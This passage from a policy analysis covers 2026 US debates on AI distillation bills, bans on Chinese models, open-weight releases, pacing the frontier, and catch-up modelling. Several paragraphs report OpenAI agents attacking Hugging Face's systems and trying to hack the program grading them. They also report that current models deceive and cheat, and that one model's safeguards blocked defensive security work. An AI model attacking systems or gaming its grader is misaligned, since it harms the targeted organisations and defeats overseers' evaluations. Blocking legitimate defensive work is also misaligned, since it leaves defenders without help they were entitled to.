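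Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, offers a better route. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021, so someone who is allowed to see information generally doesn't break it by using the information for a forbidden purpose. But a distiller who returns through false accounts after the provider has cut off access might break it. In one case, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to access protected records.

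He concludes that the government should act against false accounts and evasion but not restrict the training itself. The first two conditions in H.R. 8283 roughly match this approach. The third depends entirely on the terms of use, so a leading developer could make more conduct punishable by rewriting its terms.

Critics say such laws would hurt academics and small Western firms. H.R. 8283 applies only to foreigners, so it would not directly affect an American university or start-up. But the April text covers any foreigner who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they are based. It would cover a university group in Germany that paid for Claude under its own name and trained a model on the answers, against the terms. The United States would be unlikely to impose sanctions on the group, but its lawyers might still advise against the risk.

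A general ban on distillation could have a much wider effect, because the practice is common among American companies too. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Kratsios, who signed the White House memorandum, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

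Sanctions could also hurt American companies that do business with the targets. Cloud companies would have to check their customers more carefully. If the president froze Moonshot's property, Anysphere might have to end the commercial partnership under which it built Composer 2 on Kimi. To address these concerns, Just Security recommends exemptions and time to adjust.

### Keeping Chinese models out of American systems

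The House committee chairmen who investigated Chinese models in American business made 12 recommendations in November 2026. They want to ban the models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also want to stop companies and local governments from spending federal cybersecurity grants on the models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies, and the chairmen want to extend such restrictions to other developers.

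The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee base their argument largely on what happened with Huawei. A congressional committee warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The two committees think AI models will be even harder to trace and remove.

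Two bills would restrict the federal government's use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would require federal agencies to remove Chinese models and bar them from buying software that relies on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. It would also ban "derivative models" whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a banned model, whether through fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

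Composer 2 would clearly be a derivative, since Anysphere built it from Kimi's weights. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, SpaceX, a major defence contractor, was set to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. The rule could therefore affect one of the Pentagon's suppliers. Inkling is harder to classify, because Thinking Machines trained it from scratch and used text from Kimi only in a short stage before reinforcement learning. Whether it derives "substantially" from Kimi depends on whether officials count compute or influence, and they would have to trust the developer for much of the evidence.

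Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls the House report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". Ordinary tests might miss dangerous behaviour in any model, not only in the Chinese models the chairmen warn about. DoorDash, one of the companies they investigated, already treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrustworthy. Uren is more worried that American firms can't compete on price, since their models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. He thinks the best recommendation is to support American open-weight models.

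A ban on private use would be harder to defend in court. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out that anyone can download the models, so a ban could violate the constitutional right to free speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says officials may also worry about harming start-ups that depend on the models. According to Outlook India, both prefer rules for government suppliers, along with published findings about the risks.

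Such rules are easier to enforce because the government can make disclosure a condition of a contract. They are a reasonable way to protect government data from models with planted behaviour, if that risk is real. They would do very little to slow Chinese developers or stop criminals, who don't need a federal contract to download a model.

The investigation also found that American data-labelling companies sell training data to Chinese developers. H.R. 8283 doesn't cover these sales. A laboratory that lost access to Claude could still pay American experts for worked examples, though this would probably cost more.

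### Whether to restrict the release of weights

The Chinese releases of summer 2026 led to rumours that Washington would ban Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published a letter against "premature restrictions". The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that only its owner sees. It adds that relying on a few closed models would let one breach or failure affect a great many people. The signatories accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a problem, but want narrow legal and commercial remedies for it.

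Many of the letter's signatories have a financial interest in open models. Open models raise demand for Nvidia's chips, and Hugging Face, another signatory, hosts such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models are closed, did not sign at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) suggested that all three would gain from a crackdown on Chinese rivals. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

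Hugging Face could support the letter with a recent example. In July, OpenAI models that had gone out of control attacked the company's systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards failed to identify the work as defensive. They switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and contained the attack "very quickly", said Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning. A provider could reduce this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, but they would need access before an attack.

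Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated one. He wrote that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would protect AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it might never release.

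Amodei supports three other measures: tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and like Heim and Pilz, he worries that attackers have the advantage in biology. All three measures could benefit Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Chinese developers for customers and chips.

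Mandatory tests could still stop some open releases, depending on what happens to a model that fails. The owner of a closed model can add filters and try again, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Regulators would therefore learn little about what criminals could do with an open-weight model by testing it with its safeguards in place. If they test it without them, a very capable model may have no way to pass.

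Amodei mentions research into training dangerous knowledge separately, which might offer a solution. He would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and academics, so the burden would fall mainly on large developers. He also says the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

The European Union regulates capable open models without forbidding their release. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer that releases weights under a free and open licence can skip much of the documentation but still needs the policy and the summary. That exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious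 risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some important models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, which amounts to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. That is less than half the threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it will have to do so more often as better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability. Developers that release the weights of a model above the threshold also can't supervise the people who download it, the same difficulty they face under Amodei's tests.

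### What a longer lag would be worth

Supporters of these restrictions say even a short delay matters. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, argues that each month American progress is kept from China is another month to build safeguards. This is true for some systems, as in the earlier example of software updates, where two extra months halved the share of a well-run company's machines that were still exposed. But the benefit depends on defenders using the time, and none of the distillation bills requires them to.

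Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation would give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The company wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. It argues that a close race with China would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects a large lead to give Washington more influence over Chinese safety practices.

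The upper end of that range is hard to reach by these means alone. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute grows threefold and methods improve sixfold a year, the lag formula gives a lag of 10 months for that ratio. If Chinese laboratories also learned each new method six months late, the lag would be about 14 months. A lag of 24 months would require a compute ratio of more than 300, or about 130 with the six-month delay. The formula leaves out any speed that leaders gain by using their own models for research, a gain Anthropic expects to be considerable.

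Restrictions on distillation would probably contribute less to the lead than restrictions on chips. Chan told VOA that blocking distillation affects Chinese laboratories sooner, because it disrupts the later training behind their interim releases, but that limits on remote computing would do more to hold back their next flagship models. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3. But FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, and Amodei both see distillation as a way around the chip controls. If they are right, the two policies work better together.

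Another argument for restrictions is that the leaders' spending needs protection. A sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act said it was "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In the break-even example, extending the lead by two months was worth $1.6 billion to the leader, so copying could discourage some investment.

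There is little sign yet of a shortage of investment, however. Investors bought a record quantity of Anthropic's shares in November even though there was no new law against distillation. Most of the same $1.6 billion would come from customers, who would wait longer for a cheaper model. Sokhansanj adds that the leading companies trained their models on public knowledge, published research and open-source software. He thinks that if they could forbid others to train on their models' answers, AI and economic power would become even more concentrated.

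None of these laws could recall a model like GLM-5.3 once people have downloaded it. A think-tank analysis cited by Just Security argues that Chinese laboratories already spread capabilities among themselves through open weights and published techniques, so sanctioning a few distillers wouldn't stop the rest from benefiting. Restrictions come too late for capabilities already released, but they could still delay the next ones, since downloading GLM-5.3 doesn't give a follower the chips, data or methods to build its successor.

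Even a long lead over China would remove only part of the pressure to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how careful a team is depends on its lead over the runner-up, and for Anthropic the runner-up is OpenAI or Google. Keeping Chinese laboratories a year behind wouldn't widen the gaps between those three companies.

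## Proposals to slow or coordinate the leading firms

Another way to reduce the pressure on the leading American companies is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities at all of them so that safety work can keep up. The usual objection is that China would carry on and take the lead. Supporters reply that followers draw on the leaders' progress, through distillation and other channels, so slowing the leaders also slows the followers. Whether that's true depends on how much progress the followers could make alone.

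### Amodei's two essays and Anthropic's delay

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the option to slow down later, not a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written by Fist and Khan for the Institute for Progress, also supports preparing the option but warns that slowing AI could delay large benefits.

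Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could hijack computers across the whole internet.

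Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models deceive and cheat, so he thinks studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with China on measures ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

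*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how companies use AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff moved from capabilities work to safety projects.

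The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay affects one training run, but research continues, so Anthropic's researchers can apply whatever they have learned in the meantime when the run starts in January.

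A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic maintained it. A 60- to 90-day wait would postpone it by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A six-week pause might drop Anthropic from the leaders and still hardly slow the frontier, because OpenAI and Google would continue. It would hardly slow the followers either, since they can learn from whichever company is ahead. The argument that slower leaders mean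 slower followers therefore holds only if all the leaders slow down.

Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run start. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

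Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but companies have given them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, and a contract of that size gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy.

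### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly supported Amodei's September essay, though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk did not endorse the whole plan. Altman promised to let embedded evaluators into OpenAI, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

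On September 29, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

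Neither deadline limits how fast a company can improve its models. The audits could still help companies agree to slow down later, because they are unlikely to trust one another's promises unless someone can check that they are kept.

The FRONTIER Act would make some of these duties compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Developers of frontier models would have to disclose details of each model, prepare for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The duties would grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A June draft reserved its main obligations for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026,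 *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

The government would license competing organisations to carry out the reviews, and could revoke a licence if a reviewer did poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill includes an emergency power to shut systems down, but thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that it doesn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. It also gives enforcement to a single Commerce Department official and permanently overrides state laws, so if that official did nothing, nobody else could act. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm.

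Obernolte said in September that he hoped the bill would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Like the distillation bill, it will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders are already arguing over who should handle the subject.

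### How quickly a follower catches a leader that stops

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has a mathematical model that can test the claim about followers. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances through its own research and also closes a share of its gap with the leader each month. In a simplified form,

follower's monthly progress = a + δG,

where a is what its own research adds, G is the gap in capability and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to learn from. It catches up after

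T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the gap at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose a leading firm gains 2 points of capability a month, and a follower 12 points behind also gains 2, so it stays six months behind. Of the follower's 2 points, 0.8 come from its own research and 1.2 from the spread of the leader's capabilities, which gives it 10% of the gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower takes 9.2 months to catch up. If all 2 points came from its own research, it would take only 6 months.

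The table varies how much the follower depends on the leader, while keeping it six months behind at the start.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Points a month from own research (a) | Share of the gap closed each month (δ) | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0% | 6.0 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 5% | 7.1 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 10% | 9.2 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 15% | 15.4 |

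Suppose the leader in the 60% case pauses for three months and then resumes at full speed. During the pause, the follower gains 5.2 points instead of the 6 it would have gained without the pause, and the lead falls from 12 points to 6.8. The follower hardly slows at first because it is still learning what the leader already knew.

Slowing the leader also slows the follower, but only after a delay during which the leader's advantage is smaller. A year after the restart, the lead has recovered to 10.4 points, and the follower is 2.2 months behind where it would have been without the pause. Eventually it will be the full three months behind.

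A leader can also slow down without stopping. At half speed, 1 point a month, it would stay ahead indefinitely, though its lead would shrink towards 2 points. At a quarter of its old speed, it would advance more slowly than the follower does through its own research alone, and the follower would overtake it after about 16 months.

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and models improve. The model starts with a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, which implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Both the 12 months and the 81% are based on the AI Futures Project's judgement rather than measurement. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind without American models to follow, which also suggests heavy dependence, but the evidence for that estimate is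 thin too.

ChinaTalk estimates that a follower that can't learn from the leader at all would settle at a fixed lag, whereas in Gan's equation it would fall further behind every month if its own research is slower than the leader's. If Gan is right, cutting off the flow of ideas would create much more room for a slowdown than ChinaTalk's estimate implies.

### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

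ChinaTalk examines two ways of slowing American developers and concludes that both are compatible with an American lead. One is to restrict research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. The other is to let companies keep building at full speed but make them hold each model longer for safety tests before release.

ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to shrink the lead but not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. The lag formula used earlier gives a similar result. The leaders' 16-fold advantage in compute implied a lag of 11.5 months. Giving up half their compute would reduce the lag to 8.6 months, and giving up three-quarters would reduce it to 5.8.

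Limiting the growth of the leaders' compute would endanger their advantage more than a single cut. If they kept their compute constant while the followers tripled theirs each year, the leaders' 16-fold advantage would disappear in about two and a half years. Export controls would make such growth harder for Chinese laboratories, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep the controls during a slowdown.

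ChinaTalk doesn't count delays before release as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. If copying and other forms of following save Chinese laboratories about six months, delaying each American model's release by another six months would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best American and Chinese models might then stay the same or widen.

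The invented example supports this, if the follower can learn only from models that the leader has released. Suppose the leader starts holding each model for six months before release. While customers wait for the first delayed model, the follower gets within 3 points of the best public model but is 15 points behind the leader's best private one, compared with an original gap of 12. If the policy continues, the public gap returns to 12 points and the private gap grows to 24, or a full year.

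Some ideas would still spread through staff and gossip if companies held back their best models, and an unreleased model would be worth more to a thief. The leader would also lose sales while a follower's model came close to its best public one. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose money but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese ones. Customers who need better defences would have to wait, unless the companies gave selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

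Longer delays before release would do little to stop a company from using its newest model to build the next one, which is the danger that worries Amodei most. His waiting period would keep an American developer from using its new model for such research, but if the company has already released the model, a foreign follower could do so first. Delaying both release and research use would avoid this, but would burden the company more.

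Gan's results suggest another problem with waiting periods. In one of his scenarios, an unrestricted race between two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A rule that makes the leader use an older model for research raises the chance to 87%, because it slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Spending 5% of compute on capabilities research and 25% on safety throughout the race lowers the chance to 41%.

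Those percentages depend on assumptions that Gan chose to illustrate the model. One is that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in the unrestricted race and 86% with the better policy. The ranking of the policies is more useful than the numbers, and it supports limiting research compute, as the AI Futures Project prefers, over the waiting periods and tests of each model that Amodei emphasises.

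### Agreements between competitors

Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, and a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay new models would look much like such an agreement. Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver. A law that imposed the same pace on everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

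*The American Conservative* argues that regulation would create a cartel anyway. Anthropic and other established companies can afford expensive rules that would ruin a start-up. They would also benefit from slower competition, since each additional month a model stays on sale earns its developer at least $0.2 billion in the earlier break-even example. The objection is fair, but revenue thresholds like the one in the June draft would exempt most start-ups, and Anthropic gives up sales when it holds back its own models.

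Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. A limit on the rate of progress needs such a measure, but the indexes give different figures even for the gap between two models. Limits on compute are easier to check but may miss progress from better methods.

An agreement with China would be harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. The charge has some basis, because Amodei asks for tighter restrictions on China in the same essays, and Anthropic has written that America should "decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". But the slowdown itself would apply to American companies, so it seems poorly suited to holding back a Chinese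 rival.

The New Indian Express makes a stronger version of this objection, using a game-theory paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the paper's scenarios, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to take advantage. Amodei relies on chip controls to prevent that. In the paper, however, the follower stops racing when it believes a catastrophe would be very harmful, and a chip shortage does not persuade it to stop. That is a reason to share evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing, and Amodei welcomes the incident hotline the two governments have begun to set up.

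Any agreement would also have to be verifiable. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they couldn't. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one running an existing model for customers.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale because it requires politicians to set their rivalries aside. Lifland thinks something like the plan is necessary because he expects that making very powerful AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead.

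Gan shows why a long pause gets harder to maintain. Both countries keep adding compute while they wait, so either could make faster progress if it cheated later. In his model, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch the leader. After a year of honest pausing it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more inspections.

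With Gan's invented costs and benefits, the inspections begin to cost more than the countries gain by cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. A five-year pause would therefore need much cheaper inspections, or a limit on new compute as well as on research.

### Changing who competes and who profits

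Other proposals would replace some of the competing firms with a joint project. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body whose members would develop the most advanced AI together, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. This plan would end the race between firms, but it would require even more trust and inspection than a pause because countries would have to give up their own programmes.

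A national project would be easier to start but could worsen the international race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that such a project could provoke China into sabotage or a race of its own.

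Middle powers, such as Canada, France and Japan, could pool their resources instead. If five countries each had one-fiftieth of the leader's compute, and growth rates were the same as before, the lag formula implies that each would be about 16 months behind working alone. Together they would have a tenth of the leader's compute and be about 10 months behind. That would help countries that don't want to depend on American or Chinese companies, but it wouldn't let them determine how fast the technology advances.

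CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the usual model for a pooled AI project. Its annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, whereas OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If a pooled project did reach the frontier, it would add another competitor, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, developers take less care when there are more competitors. The project would reduce competitive pressure only if it replaced existing developers or gave its members enough influence to negotiate a slower pace.

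Limiting investors' returns would leave the firms in place but change what they compete for. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

A cap like this matters most to investors betting on an unlikely success. If an investment has a 1% chance of returning 500 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, it pays back five times the stake on average, but with a 100-fold cap it only breaks even. By 2026 the same cap would have had no effect on a new investor, because OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March and 100 times that is about $85 trillion, most of the world's yearly economic output.

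OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares. A year earlier, it had said that investors providing such large sums wanted conventional equity. Altman said the cap had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer made sense with many strong competitors. In place of profits above the cap, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation also appoints the company's board.

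OpenAI's old cap on investor returns would have given its nonprofit nearly everything from an extraordinary success, while the new arrangement gives it a share of ordinary successes too. Removing the cap also removed a reason for investors to prefer OpenAI's rivals. A low cap might weaken the race if it applied to every leading firm, but a firm that adopts one alone mostly loses investors to its competitors.

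OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, which makes the promise hard to enforce.

Firms would have less reason to hurry if each gained something when another succeeded, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model. Google already owns part of Anthropic, so it would profit if Anthropic won. If all the leading firms held such stakes in one another, the antitrust problem would return, since competitors that own shares in one another also have less reason to compete on price.
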